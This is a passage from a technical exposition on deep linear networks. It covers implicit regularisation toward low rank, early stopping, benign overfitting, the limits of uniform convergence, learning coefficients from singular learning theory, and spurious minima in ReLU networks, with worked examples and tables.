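Suppose the true function is y = x_1 + x_2 with white inputs, and the only training example is x = (1, 0) with y = 1. Every map A = (1, b) fits this example exactly, so its training loss is zero. Its population risk is ½(b − 1)², which is 0 for b = 1 and 50 for b = 11. The landscape theorems cannot determine which of these maps training reaches, because all of them are global minima.

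With a single layer, the gradient with respect to A is (a_1 − 1, 0), where a_1 is the first entry of A, so training never changes the second entry. Training from zero ends at (1, 0), which has a population risk of 0.5, and training from (0, 1) ends at the true map.

Adding a hidden unit with incoming weights u and c and outgoing weight v gives A = (vu, vc). The example has x_2 = 0, so c keeps its starting value, but b = vc still changes because v does. If all three weights start at the same value ε between 0 and 1, gradient flow brings u and v to 1 and ends at A = (1, ε). Adding more layers of one unit each gives the same result. The risk is 0.405 when the weights start at 0.1 and 0.125 when they start at 0.5. If u and v start at 0.5 but c starts at −0.5, the risk is 1.125. Larger starting weights therefore leave b further from zero, which can lower or raise the risk depending on the sign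 of c.

The step size can also affect which minimum training reaches. At a minimum, the largest Hessian eigenvalue here is u² + v², and gradient descent with step size η normally cannot settle where this exceeds 2/η, because each step overshoots by more than the last. When training starts at v = 4, u = 0.1 and c = 0.25, very small steps end at v ≈ 4.01 and b ≈ 1.00. With η = 0.15, u² + v² must be below 13.3, so the weights oscillate until v has fallen to about 3.05, and training ends at b ≈ 0.76. The larger step makes the prediction worse in this case, but with c = 0.33 it would have made it better.

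### Why small weights give the minimum-norm map

Let z be any direction orthogonal to all the training inputs. The gradient for W_1 is a sum of terms that each end in some x_iᵀ, so multiplying it by z gives zero. W_1 z therefore never changes, and at the end of training

A z = W_L ··· W_2 W_1(0) z,

where W_1(0) is the first layer at the start. If that layer starts small and the others stay bounded, A z is close to zero. On the training inputs themselves, a network that reaches zero loss must output the targets. Together these conditions determine A up to a small error:

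A ≈ Y X⁺,

where the columns of X and Y are the training inputs and targets, and X⁺ is the pseudoinverse of X. This is the map of smallest Frobenius norm that fits the data, since any other adds something in the orthogonal directions.

We did not use the depth or the number of outputs, and the step size matters only because training has to converge. A deep linear network with small starting weights therefore agrees with ordinary regression started from zero, though it takes a different path. In the example, the map is (1, 0).

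### Missing outputs and low rank

The argument fails when the sample includes only some of the outputs for each input, as in matrix completion. The task there is to recover an unknown matrix from a few of its entries, such as a table of film ratings from the ratings that viewers gave. Entry (i, j) is output i for the input with a one in position j and zeros elsewhere. The training loss is half the sum of squared errors on the observed entries. It is convex in A, so without a bottleneck every local minimum is still global.

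In *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019) trained linear networks of two, three and four layers to complete random 100 × 100 matrices of ranks 5 and 10. All hidden widths were 100, so the networks could represent matrices of any rank. Networks of all three depths recovered the matrices well from many entries, but with few entries, three and four layers did much better than two.

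Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured in 2017 that small steps from small weights lead to the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values. The experiments contradict this when few entries are known, because the networks then found maps with a larger nuclear norm than necessary but a lower *effective rank*, a continuous measure of how many singular values matter. The effect was stronger with three layers than with two. Smaller steps had little effect. Smaller starting weights moved the two-layer results towards lower rank but did not affect the deeper networks.

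The preference comes from the speed at which singular values grow. Under gradient flow from balanced weights, Arora and colleagues prove that each singular value σ of A, with singular vectors u and v, follows

dσ/dt = −L σ^(2−2/L) uᵀGv,

where G is the gradient of the loss with respect to A. This extends the earlier growth equation for one component to any analytic loss. Large singular values speed up and small ones stall, more so at greater depth.

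For a small case, let A be a diagonal 2 × 2 matrix and suppose that the data reveal only the sum a_11 + ½a_22. Start both entries at 0.001, with balanced diagonal layers. By the time a_11 reaches 1, integrating the equation gives:

| Layers | a_22 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.032 |
| 3 | 0.0060 |
| 4 | 0.0038 |

Training a one-layer network spreads the answer over both entries, which minimises the Frobenius norm. Training a deeper network puts nearly all of it into one entry, which brings the map close to rank one and nearly minimises the nuclear norm. This example therefore does not distinguish a bias toward low rank from a bias toward low nuclear norm.

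Without weight decay, training a network of more than two layers does not in general choose the global minimum that weight decay would favour. Weight decay penalises A by the sum of the σ_i^(2/L), which is the nuclear norm for two layers and moves towards the rank as depth increases. Arora and colleagues prove that for certain measurements, networks of every depth from two upwards minimise the nuclear norm in the limit of small starting weights, if they reach zero loss. In one such case the network ends at diag(1, 1, 0), although adding a small ε to entries (1, 2) and (2, 1) would fit equally well. This would change the two nonzero singular values to 1 + ε and 1 − ε, which lowers the sum of their p-th powers for every p between 0 and 1. Arora and colleagues suspected that no norm could describe the choice of minimum in general.

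### A case where every norm grows

Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, used a 2 × 2 matrix to show that training need not choose a solution with minimal norm. The data give a_12 = a_21 = 1 and a_22 = 0, and a_11 is missing, so every solution has determinant −1. The usual matrix norms are smallest at a_11 = 0, and for any norm, a_11 is bounded among solutions whose norm is nearly minimal.

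Suppose that the starting map has a positive determinant, as it does with probability ½ for the usual random weights. Under gradient flow from balanced weights, the factor σ^(2−2/L) stops a singular value from crossing zero, so the determinant stays positive. The network can then approach zero loss but never reach it. If the loss is ℓ < ½, then |a_22| is at most √(2ℓ), and a_12 and a_21 are at least 1 − √(2ℓ). A positive determinant requires a_11 a_22 > a_12 a_21, and so

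|a_11| > (1 − √(2ℓ))² / √(2ℓ).

At a loss of 0.0001, |a_11| is already above 68. As the loss goes to zero, |a_11| and every norm of the map go to infinity. The smaller singular value shrinks to zero, so the map approaches rank one.

Razin and Cohen prove that the loss goes to zero for two layers whose product starts at a small multiple of the identity. In their experiments, the missing entry grew as the loss fell, most clearly with at least three layers. The effect doesn't depend on a_22 being exactly zero. With a_22 = 0.01, a solution with a positive determinant needs a_11 > 100. So no norm explains which solution training reaches, and Razin and Cohen propose to think of training as minimising rank.

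The same example shows that a bias toward low rank can be harmful. If the true value of the missing entry is 0, the test error grows without limit as the training loss falls. The bias helps in Arora and colleagues' experiments because the matrices there have low rank. "Minimising rank" is only an approximate description, since gradient flow does not search all solutions for the one of lowest rank. Wendin and Altafini use "greedy low rank" to describe the behaviour near the origin, where the network adds components one at a time.

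### When to stop training

When the targets are noisy, the map that fits the sample exactly also fits the noise, and stopping earlier can predict better. Take a single layer that starts at zero, and a direction in which the sample inputs have second moment μ and are uncorrelated with the other directions. If the true weight is b and the target noise has variance ν², least squares estimates b with variance ν²/(nμ). By time t, gradient flow has learned a fraction q = 1 − exp(−μt) of that estimate. The expected squared error in the weight is

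b²(1 − q)² + q² ν²/(nμ),

and it is smallest at q = b²/(b² + ν²/(nμ)), before training is complete. If the two terms in the denominator are equal, stopping halfway cuts the error to half of what both full training and no training would give. Directions with small μ have the noisiest estimates, but the network also learns them last.

Depth changes the order in which training learns the components of Â*. Suppose the sample has white inputs and Â* = diag(2, 0.1), where the second entry is noise. A one-layer network learns half of each entry by t = 0.7. A network with two balanced layers and both components starting at 0.0001 learns half of the first entry by t = 2.5, but takes until t = 35 to learn half of the second. Between t = 5 and t = 20, it has learned the first entry completely and at most about 5% of the second. Stopping on this plateau gives nearly the best rank-one map.

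In *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, Advani, Saxe and Sompolinsky (2017) derived whole learning curves of this kind for large random data sets. Overtraining is worst when the number of free parameters is close to the number of samples, and milder in both smaller and larger networks. With fewer samples than inputs, some directions stay at their starting values, as W_1 z did above, so good predictions require small starting weights. Lampinen and Ganguli (2018) derived training and test curves for deep linear networks and found that the error at the best stopping time depends mainly on the structure of the task and hardly on the size of the network.

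For a network trained to the end, the average test error with white Gaussian inputs has a simple formula. If the true map is a single row of norm 1 and n < d_0 − 1, the minimum-norm map has an average population risk of

½(1 − n/d_0) + ½ν² n/(d_0 − n − 1)

above the unavoidable ½ν². The first term is the part of the truth that lies outside the span of the samples. The second is the cost of fitting the noise. For n > d_0 + 1, the first term vanishes and the second becomes ½ν² d_0/(n − d_0 − 1). With 100 samples and ν² = 1:

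| Inputs d_0 | Missed signal | Fitted noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 90 | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 110 | 0.05 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 200 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.51 |
| 10,000 | 0.495 | 0.005 | 0.50 |

The error peaks where d_0 is close to n and then falls again, a pattern known as double descent. But a network that always outputs zero has an excess risk of 0.5, so the low values at the bottom do not show that the network predicts well. With 10,000 white inputs, the network has learned almost nothing, although the noise adds little to its error.

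### When fitting noise does little harm

To learn the signal and still hide the noise, a network needs inputs with unequal variances. Let one input have variance 1 and carry the whole signal, with true weight 1, and let 10,000 more inputs have variance 0.0001 each and no effect on the target. Take 100 samples and ν² = 1 again. The many weak inputs let the minimum-norm map fit each sample's noise separately, at little cost to other predictions. Approximating their contribution to XᵀX by the identity, we get three sources of excess risk:

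- an error of about ν²/n = 0.01 in the strong weight from noise;
- a cost of about ν²n/10,000 = 0.01 for the noise stored in the weak weights;
- a shrinkage of the strong weight by about 1%, which costs 0.0001.

Half their sum is 0.01, compared with 0.50 for the same number of white inputs. The network fits every noisy target exactly and still predicts almost as well as possible.

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, turned this into a general condition. Order the input variances v_1 ≥ v_2 ≥ ..., and let k be the smallest number for which the variances after the k-th add up to at least a constant times n v_(k+1). If k is small compared with n, the noise costs, up to constants,

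ν²(k/n + n/R), where R = (Σ_(i>k) v_i)² / Σ_(i>k) v_i².

R measures how many weak directions there are over which the noise can be spread. In the example, k = 1 and R = 10,000, so both terms are 0.01. Near-optimal predictions therefore require k to be much smaller than n and R much larger. This is a demanding condition on the data. White inputs meet it only when d_0 is far greater than n, and in that case the signal is lost.

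Chatterji and Long (2022) extended the result to deep linear networks in *Deep Linear Networks can Benignly Overfit when Shallow Ones Do*. They analyze starting weights whose middle layers have spectral norm 1, in which case every layer stays within 1/(2L) of its start. Depth makes little difference to how much fitting the noise harms prediction because, by the formula for A z, the fitted map is Y X⁺, the same as in regression, plus a remainder that is small if the first layer starts small.

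### Inputs with one strong direction

Two papers from 2026 give exact results for inputs whose variance is 1 + h along one direction, the *spike*, and 1 in every direction orthogonal to it, where h > 0. Let c be the cosine of the angle between the spike and the true weight vector, which has length 1.

*The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics* (Watanabe, Karakida and Teramae, 2026) studies two-layer networks with one output, noiseless targets and small starting weights. With plentiful data, training has two phases. The first layer grows in the direction of Σ_xy, which the spike tilts towards its own direction, and then turns towards the true weights. The second phase disappears if the spike is aligned with the true weights or orthogonal to them, because Σ_xy then already points in their direction.

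For n < d_0, with both large, they find the share of the target's variance that the trained network fails to predict:

(1 − n/d_0) · [1 − c² + c²(1 + h)/(1 + hn/d_0)²] / (1 + hc²).

With three times as many inputs as samples, this is 67% for white inputs. A spike with h = 20 leaves it at 67% if c = 0 but lowers it to 22% if c = 0.3 and 9% if c = 0.5. Simulations with 3,000 inputs agree closely with the formula.

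Part of this improvement comes from a larger denominator, because an aligned spike also increases the target's variance. The squared error falls only if h exceeds (d_0/n)² − 2d_0/n. This threshold is 3 when d_0/n = 3 and 80 when d_0/n = 10, so a moderate spike raises the squared error when data are scarce.

*Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* asks whether the very first gradient step already helps. It takes an infinitely wide network, makes one step of size η, and then fits the targets by ridge regression on the features of hidden layer ℓ. Ridge regression adds a penalty λ on squared weights to least squares. The step stretches the features along one direction that correlates with the targets, by an amount proportional to

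η² ℓ(ℓ + 1)(2ℓ + 1)/6,

so the same step has 14 times as much effect on the third layer as on the first. The resulting predictor is simply the ridge predictor on the raw inputs multiplied by a constant of at least 1. This undoes some of the shrinkage that the penalty causes, which reduces bias but amplifies noise.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the spike. With ψ = n/d_0 < 1, the step beats every choice of λ on the raw inputs if

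(1 + hψ)² / (h(1 + h)(1 − ψ)²) < c²/ν² < (1 + hψ)³ / (h(1 + h)(1 − ψ)³).

For ψ = 0.5 and h = 10, the condition holds when c²/ν² lies between 1.3 and 15.7, though it is sufficient rather than necessary. With white inputs, or a spike orthogonal to the truth, no step beats ridge regression with λ = ν². At λ = 0 the constant is exactly 1, so the step makes no difference to a network that fits the data exactly. This agrees with the minimum-norm argument, because stretching the features along a combination of the training inputs leaves the fitted weights in the span of those inputs, where only one map fits.

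### Can uniform convergence explain good predictions?

These results compute the error of the particular map that training finds. A uniform bound must also cover other maps, and it can still be uninformative when restricted to maps that training could plausibly produce. Nagarajan and Kolter proved this with a linear classifier in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019).

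In a version with one signal coordinate, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first input is 2y/√n, and the other D inputs are independent Gaussian noise with variance 32/D. Training starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step of size 1 on the loss, which is the sum over the n samples of −y times the output. The first weight becomes 2√n, and the noise weights become the sum of y_i z_i, where z_i is the noise in sample i.

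On a fresh input, the signal contributes 4y to the output and the noise adds a random error with a standard deviation of about 32√(n/D). With n = 100 and D = 102,400 this is 1, so the classifier gets the sign wrong about 3 times in 100,000. On a training input, the stored noise includes that input's own noise z_i, whose inner product with itself adds a further y‖z_i‖² ≈ 32y, so the output is about 36y.

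If we reverse the sign of the noise in every training input but keep the signals and labels, the classifier outputs about 4y − 32y = −28y. It gets every example in the reversed sample wrong, although its error on fresh data is almost zero. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the reversed sample is exactly as likely as the original. A uniform bound that holds with probability above ½ must therefore hold for both some sample and its reversal. The classifier trained on the original sample has a gap of almost 1 between its error on the reversed sample and its error on fresh data. Even the tightest such bound, limited to classifiers that training produces from typical samples, must therefore be almost 1, which makes it nearly useless.

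This concerns how a uniform bound can fail, not how often it does on real tasks. In *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan (2021) reports a separate empirical problem, which is that existing bounds can miss the fact that test error falls as the training set grows. He first suspected that networks have unusually large margins around their training data, but found no strong evidence for this.

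The main reply is that a bound need not cover predictors that fail on the observed sample. The classifier gets the whole reversed sample wrong, so a bound restricted to predictors with zero training error need not cover that pair. In 2020 Lijia Zhou, Danica Sutherland and Nathan Srebro made this argument for a noisy regression problem where the minimum-norm map is known to predict well. They proved that a uniform bound on the gap cannot explain this success, but a uniform bound on the error of all exact fits with small norm can. The restrictions to exact fits and to small norm are both necessary. In the example with one sample, the risk of the exact fits (1, b) is unbounded, but those with |b| ≤ B have a risk of at most ½(1 + B)², and for B = 0 this bound equals the true risk of 0.5.

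Koehler and colleagues extended the idea to general Gaussian inputs in 2021. They bound the squared error of every exact fit with squared norm at most B². When a few strong directions stand out from many weak ones, the bound is approximately B² times the total variance of the weak directions, divided by n. In the example with 10,000 weak inputs, the minimum-norm map has a squared norm of about 100 and the weak variances add up to 1, so the bound is about 1, close to the true squared error of 1.02.

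## How many parameters count when the minima are degenerate?

For a learner that averages over weights by Bayes' rule, the effective number of parameters is 2κ, where κ is the *learning coefficient*. In a deep linear network, 2κ is at most the number of entries of A, however many weights the network has, and it is smaller if the true map has low rank. The earlier network with 200 weights has 100 effective parameters if the true map is invertible and 75 if it is zero.

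Classical statistics gives an expected error of p/(2n) for a model with p parameters and n samples. That result requires an isolated minimum with an invertible Hessian, which a deep linear network never has. In 2001 Sumio Watanabe began developing *singular learning theory*, which replaces p/2 with κ.

### The volume of good weights

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior distribution over the weights, multiplies it by the probability that each setting of the weights gives to the data, and normalizes the result to get the posterior. It predicts by averaging over the posterior. If the targets are A*x plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, and the network can represent A*, the posterior is proportional to the prior times exp(−n × empirical risk). Weights whose population risk exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n lose almost all their probability, so the important quantity is the volume of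 weights whose population risk is within about 1/n of the minimum.

Let V(ε) be the volume of the weights, within some bounded region, whose population risk is within ε of the minimum. For small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^κ (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) uses this law to define the learning coefficient κ and its *multiplicity* m, a positive integer. In a regular model the risk is nearly quadratic around its minimum, so the good weights fill an ellipsoid whose radii are proportional to √ε. V(ε) is then proportional to ε^(p/2), so κ = p/2 and m = 1.

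To get from volume to error, let the learner predict each example from the ones before it. After n examples its accumulated excess loss is about −log V(1/n), which is

κ log n − (m − 1) log log n

up to a bounded term. Graziani (2026), in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*, checks the conditions for this expansion under Gaussian noise. The increase from one example to the next is the expected error on a fresh example, about

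κ/n − (m − 1)/(n log n).

For ordinary regression with d_0 inputs and one output, κ = d_0/2 and the error is d_0/(2n), which agrees with the earlier least-squares formula when n is large.

### A chain of single weights

Suppose a network has L layers of one weight each, the input has second moment 1, and the true product of the weights is zero. The excess risk is then ½(w_1 ··· w_L)², which is at most ε when the absolute value of the product is at most δ = √(2ε).

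Draw the weights uniformly from [−1, 1]. Each −log|w_i| then follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the product is below δ when the sum of these L variables exceeds t = log(1/δ). The probability of this is

δ (1 + t + t²/2! + ... + t^(L−1)/(L−1)!).

For small ε the last term dominates, so V(ε) is proportional to ε^(1/2) (log 1/ε)^(L−1). **Hence κ = ½ and m = L.**

If the true product a* is nonzero, no weight is zero at a minimum. The product a then changes at first order when any weight changes, so we can use a as one of the L coordinates. The excess risk ½(a − a*)² depends only on that coordinate, so V(ε) is proportional to √ε, which gives κ = ½ and m = 1. A regular model with L weights has κ = L/2, so a chain of 50 weights counts as one parameter rather than 50.

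*Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) points out that the chain has κ = ½, because the minima form L crossing hyperplanes, one for each w_i = 0. Calculating κ from the flattest direction alone gives the wrong answer. Moving all the weights together from the origin to s produces a loss of ½s^(2L), and a model with a single weight and that loss would have κ = 1/(2L). The value ½ depends on each weight entering the product only once. Graziani shows that a model with output b·a^r, where r ≥ 2, has κ = 1/(2r) if the true output is zero.

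The multiplicity does not change the leading rate, but its effect fades slowly. The next table uses ε = 0.00005, which corresponds to about 20,000 examples. Its last column gives the exponent of ε that describes how V(ε) changes near that point.

| Layers | Share of weights with excess risk below ε | Exponent at this ε |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 5.6% | 0.41 |
| 3 | 16% | 0.33 |
| 5 | 51% | 0.18 |

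All four exponents tend to ½ as ε goes to zero. But with five layers and 20,000 examples, the Bayesian error is closer to 0.18/n than to 0.5/n. In a regular model with three weights and loss ½(w_1² + w_2² + w_3²), only 0.00005% of weight settings have a loss below this ε.

### Aoyagi's formula

Researchers have exact values of κ for only a few kinds of model. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) lists some mixture models, restricted Boltzmann machines and Bayesian networks, along with linear networks of any depth, for which Miki Aoyagi calculated κ in 2024. Aoyagi's *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025) restates the result and extends it to networks with bias terms.

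Let r be the rank of the true map, and let Δ_i = d_i − r be the spare width of layer i, counting the input and output. Select the ℓ + 1 smallest spare widths, with ℓ chosen so that their sum s is at least ℓ times each selected Δ_i and less than ℓ times each of the others. Let q be the sum of the squares of the selected Δ_i, and let a = s − ℓ(⌈s/ℓ⌉ − 1), where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Then

κ = ½ r(d_0 + d_L − r) + s²/(4ℓ) − q/4 + a(ℓ − a)/(4ℓ),

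and the multiplicity is a(ℓ − a) + 1.

Take widths 5, 4, 4 and 5 and a true map of rank 1. The spare widths are 4, 3, 3 and 4. All four qualify, since their sum of 14 is at least 3 × 4. So ℓ = 3, s = 14, q = 50 and a = 2, and

κ = 4.5 + 16.33 − 12.5 + 0.17 = 8.5,

with multiplicity 3. The network has 56 weights, so a regular model of the same size would have κ = 28. Even the 25 entries of A would give 12.5. The first term, 4.5, is half the number of parameters needed to describe a 5 × 5 matrix of rank 1. The other 4 is the price of the capacity that the true map does not use.

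With every width equal to 5 and a true map of rank 1, the formula gives:

| Layers | Weights | κ | Multiplicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 12.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 50 | 10.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 75 | 10 | 3 |
| 4 | 100 | 9.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 250 | 9.5 | 25 |

Adding layers reduces the Bayesian error, even though it adds weights. The error stops falling once the number of layers reaches the spare width, which is 4 here, and after that only the multiplicity grows. If the true map has full rank and there is no bottleneck, adding layers doesn't reduce the error, and κ = d_0 d_L/2 at every depth.

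The rank in the formula is the exact rank, which is a strong idealisation. Suppose the true map has a second component with singular value 0.001. With white inputs, ignoring this component raises the risk by only 0.0000005, so it is hard to detect until n is in the millions. The formula includes it in full at every n because the formula describes the limit of infinite n.

### Counting equations

Aoyagi's formula is hard to interpret, but Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024), in *Geometry of the fibers of the multiplication map*, found that κ is simply half the codimension of the set of weights that produce A*. The codimension is the dimension of the whole weight space minus the dimension of this set. In general, half the codimension is only an upper bound on κ. Because deep linear networks attain this bound, they call them "mildly singular".

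Two 2 × 2 layers with a true map of zero show how this works. The condition W_2W_1 = 0 holds on three pieces of the eight-dimensional weight space:

- W_1 = 0, which imposes four equations;
- W_2 = 0, which also imposes four;
- both layers have rank at most 1 and W_2 cancels the one direction that W_1 outputs, which imposes three.

The last piece imposes three equations because each layer's determinant must be zero and one angle must match. It is the largest piece, so κ = 3/2, even though A has four entries. Fewer equations are needed for the layers to map every input to zero together than for one layer to do so alone. For the 200-weight network with a true map of zero, the smallest number of equations is 75, which occurs when each layer has rank 5.

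For a true map of rank r, they subtract r from every width, solve the problem for the zero map, and add r(d_0 + d_L − r) equations for specifying A* itself. They also found, to their surprise, that the order of the widths does not affect the codimension. Networks with widths 2, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 2 have 10 and 12 weights, but both have κ = 2 for a true map of zero. (The number of largest pieces is not always the multiplicity. In the ten-layer network in the last table there are 210 such pieces, while m = 25.)

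### Measuring κ at one minimum

Global minima that compute the same map can have different volumes of low-loss parameters around them. Restricting V(ε) to a small neighbourhood of one minimum gives that minimum's *local learning coefficient*, and the smallest of these is the κ of the whole model. Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, give an example with widths 5, 3, 2 and 1 where the true map is zero. If one layer is zero and the others have full rank, the local coefficient is 5/2 when the first layer is zero, 3/2 when the middle layer is zero and 1 when the last layer is zero.

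For most networks nobody can calculate these numbers, so researchers estimate them by sampling. Near a minimum θ*, the sampler draws weights with probability proportional to exp(−nβ × loss), where β = 1/log n. If V(ε) is proportional to ε^κ, the excess loss ε of a drawn weight has density proportional to ε^(κ−1) exp(−nβε). This is a gamma distribution with mean κ/(nβ), which suggests the estimate

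κ̂ = nβ (average loss of the samples − loss at θ*).

In practice, the samplers take gradient steps on random batches, add Gaussian noise, and use a penalty to stay near θ*. The usual proofs that such samplers converge do not apply to deep linear networks, because they assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows, and the loss, a polynomial of degree 2L, violates it. Instead, we can check the estimates against Aoyagi's exact values.

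Furman and Lau compared estimates of the local learning coefficient with Aoyagi's values for networks with up to 100 million weights. They generated random weight matrices, reduced the rank of about half of them, and used the resulting linear map as the true function. The estimates closely followed Aoyagi's values across several orders of magnitude, including when SGD first had to find the minimum. But Aoyagi's value is the smallest coefficient in the model, and the coefficient they estimated, at a random minimum, may be larger.

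Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, removed this ambiguity by constructing minima whose local coefficients they could calculate. For the most degenerate minima, where every layer has the same rank as the true map, Aoyagi's formula applies directly, and they tested networks of about 100,000 to 100 million weights. For more typical minima they had to solve a series of integer optimisation problems, which limited them to about 10,000 weights. They tested five samplers:

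- In the networks with 10 million weights, every sampler had an average error near zero at some step size. For plain stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), the standard method, many runs at those step sizes broke down numerically.
- Versions of SGLD that adapt the step for each weight, as the optimizers RMSProp and Adam do, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes in the larger networks.
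- In the small networks, plain SGLD was accurate at typical minima but gave values that were too low at the most degenerate ones. The adaptive versions gave values that were too high at typical minima, which Hitchcock and Hoogland could not explain.

The estimates are therefore accurate enough to be useful, but their bias depends on how degenerate the minimum is, which is what they are meant to measure. Hitchcock and Hoogland also warn that deep linear networks do not cover every form of degeneracy, because κ in these networks always equals half a codimension.

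### Learners that are not Bayesian

Gradient descent ends at one setting of the weights and does not average over the posterior, so its error need not be κ/n, and in a linear network without a bottleneck it generally is not. Once n exceeds d_0, training such a network to a global minimum gives ordinary least squares. Its excess risk is about d_0 d_L/(2n) whatever the rank of the true map, so the degeneracy does not reduce it. For the ten-layer network of width 5, this risk is 12.5/n, compared with 9.5/n for the Bayesian learner. Stopping early can help, but whether it does depends on the path of training, which κ does not describe.

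Furman and Lau wrote in 2024 that nobody knew whether the link between κ and generalisation holds outside the Bayesian setting. In November 2026, Muta and Imaizumi proved a bound for any learner whose weights end up within a small distance δ of a global minimum θ_0 of the population risk. With high probability,

population risk ≤ empirical risk + c √(κ/n) + Cδ² + η,

where κ is the local coefficient at θ_0, the constants c and C depend on the loss near θ_0, and η is a small margin that sets the probability. The proof uses a finite grid like Zhou and Feng's, but only near θ_0, and the number of grid points grows with exponent 2κ instead of p.

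The bound holds only if the learner ends up near a minimum of the population risk, and it does not show that gradient descent gets that close. The term Cδ² also stays the same as n grows, unless the learner gets closer to θ_0.

κ enters the proof only at the last step. Muta and Imaizumi first obtain a grid whose exponent is the rank of the Hessian at θ_0, then replace that rank with 2κ, which they prove is never smaller. Keeping the rank would give a bound at least as tight. In one of their examples, with widths 3, 2 and 10 and a true map of rank 1, the network has 26 weights, 2κ is 14 and the Hessian has rank 12. The extra 2 comes from higher-order terms in the loss. Singular learning theory was designed to capture these terms, but the term Cδ² already covers them in this bound.

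## Which results carry over to nonlinear networks?

The results about how training proceeds carry over to nonlinear networks better than the guarantee against spurious local minima. Nonlinear networks that start with small weights still tend to learn in stages, with simpler functions first, but even a slight nonlinearity can create spurious local minima.

| Linear networks | With activation functions |
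|---|---|
| Every local minimum is global | False for almost any data set with ReLU-like activations |
| The gap between the two risks shrinks like 1/√n | Still true for bounded weights, but the risk no longer depends only on second moments |
| The stationary points of the two risks match | Proved where the Hessian is invertible, which rules out most large networks |
| Gradient flow conserves the differences between the layers' squared norms | Exact for ReLU, approximate near the origin for smooth activations |
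| From small weights, training learns one component at a time | Common in experiments, proved for the first stage and for special cases |

### Slight nonlinearities create bad minima

The rectified linear unit (ReLU) is a common activation function that returns max(0, z). A milder version multiplies positive numbers by 1 + ε and leaves negative numbers unchanged. For small ε it is almost linear, but Yun and colleagues showed in 2018 that it already creates a spurious local minimum in a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output. The training set has three examples:

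| Input | Target |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 |
| (½, ½) | 1 |

When all four first-layer weights are 1/(4(1 + ε)), both output weights are ⅔ and the biases are zero, the network outputs ⅓ for every example, and half the sum of squared errors is ⅓. Both hidden units receive positive inputs on all three examples, even after any small change to the weights. In this region the network's output is a linear function of its input plus a constant. The third input is halfway between the other two, so the third output must be the average of the other two outputs. Under that restriction, predicting ⅓ for every example minimizes the squared error, so the point is a local minimum.

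But the network can fit the data exactly. It does so when the hidden units have incoming weights (1/(1 + ε), −1) and (−1, 1/(1 + ε)) and both output weights are −(1 + ε)/ε. The hidden units then output (1, −1) on the first example, (−1, 1) on the second, and −ε/(2(1 + ε)) each on the third, so the network outputs 0, 0 and 1.

For ε = 0.01 these output weights are −101, and they grow without bound as ε goes to zero. At ε = 0 the exact fit no longer exists and the point with loss ⅓ is a global minimum, as the linear theorem requires. The nonlinearity makes this point spurious by allowing a better solution far away. Yun and colleagues found the same two loss values, ⅓ and 0, on this data set with the sigmoid, tanh and several other activations.

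They also proved that a network with ReLU-like activations, one output and one hidden layer of at least two units has infinitely many spurious local minima on any data set with distinct inputs that a linear model cannot fit exactly. These minima have the same loss as linear regression. The proof constructs them by taking the least-squares fit, raising the hidden biases until every hidden unit receives a positive input on every example, and correcting for this with the output bias. The network is again locally linear, so no small change can beat linear regression. Extra hidden units don't remove these minima because the same construction works at any width.

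ReLU networks can also have local minima with higher loss than linear regression. If every hidden unit receives a negative input on every example, the network outputs a constant, and small changes to the hidden weights have no effect. When the output bias equals the average target, this is a local minimum.

Earlier counterexamples were more specialised. Zhou and Liang gave a data set on which a ReLU network has a spurious local minimum. They also described the stationary points of ReLU networks with one hidden layer, but with more than one hidden unit their description covers only certain regions of the weight space. Itay Safran and Ohad Shamir studied the population risk with Gaussian inputs and targets that come from a ReLU network of the same size. Yun and colleagues report that Safran and Shamir used extensive experiments and computer-assisted checks to find spurious local minima with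 six or more hidden units. More data cannot remove these minima because they are minima of the population risk.

In 2018, Simon Du and colleagues found that the population risk of a small convolutional network can have a spurious local minimum, but that gradient descent still reaches the global minimum with probability at least ¼.

### Kawaguchi's reduction to a linear network

Kawaguchi also extended the linear theorem to ReLU networks, under an assumption that real networks violate. The output of a ReLU network is a sum over all paths from an input to the output. Each path contributes

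(input) × (product of the weights along the path) × z,

where z is 1 if every ReLU on the path is active and 0 otherwise. Kawaguchi assumes that each z is a random variable that equals 1 with the same probability ρ, independently of the inputs and the weights. Averaging over z replaces it with ρ. After division by ρ, the sum over paths is exactly the output of a deep linear network, so every theorem about the linear loss applies.

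In a real network, the inputs and weights determine z. A hidden unit that computes max(0, x), for instance, is active exactly when x is positive. Making z independent of x prevents the network from using different units for different inputs. For example, max(0, x) + max(0, −x) equals |x|, so two ReLU units can fit the target 1 at both x = 1 and x = −1. The averaged network can only output ax, so its lowest average loss on this task is ½.

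The reduction also replaces the average loss with the loss of the average output, which is lower. For a single path with ρ = ½ and average output a, the average loss is ½(a − y)² + ½a², while Kawaguchi's loss is only ½(a − y)².

Anna Choromanska and colleagues had introduced both parts of the assumption, along with five other assumptions, and themselves called the independence unrealistic. Kawaguchi dropped most of the seven. Zhou and Feng proposed using the same reduction to extend their results to ReLU networks, which would require the same assumption. The theorem of Yun and colleagues shows that the conclusion is false for actual ReLU networks.

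### Very wide networks have no bad basins

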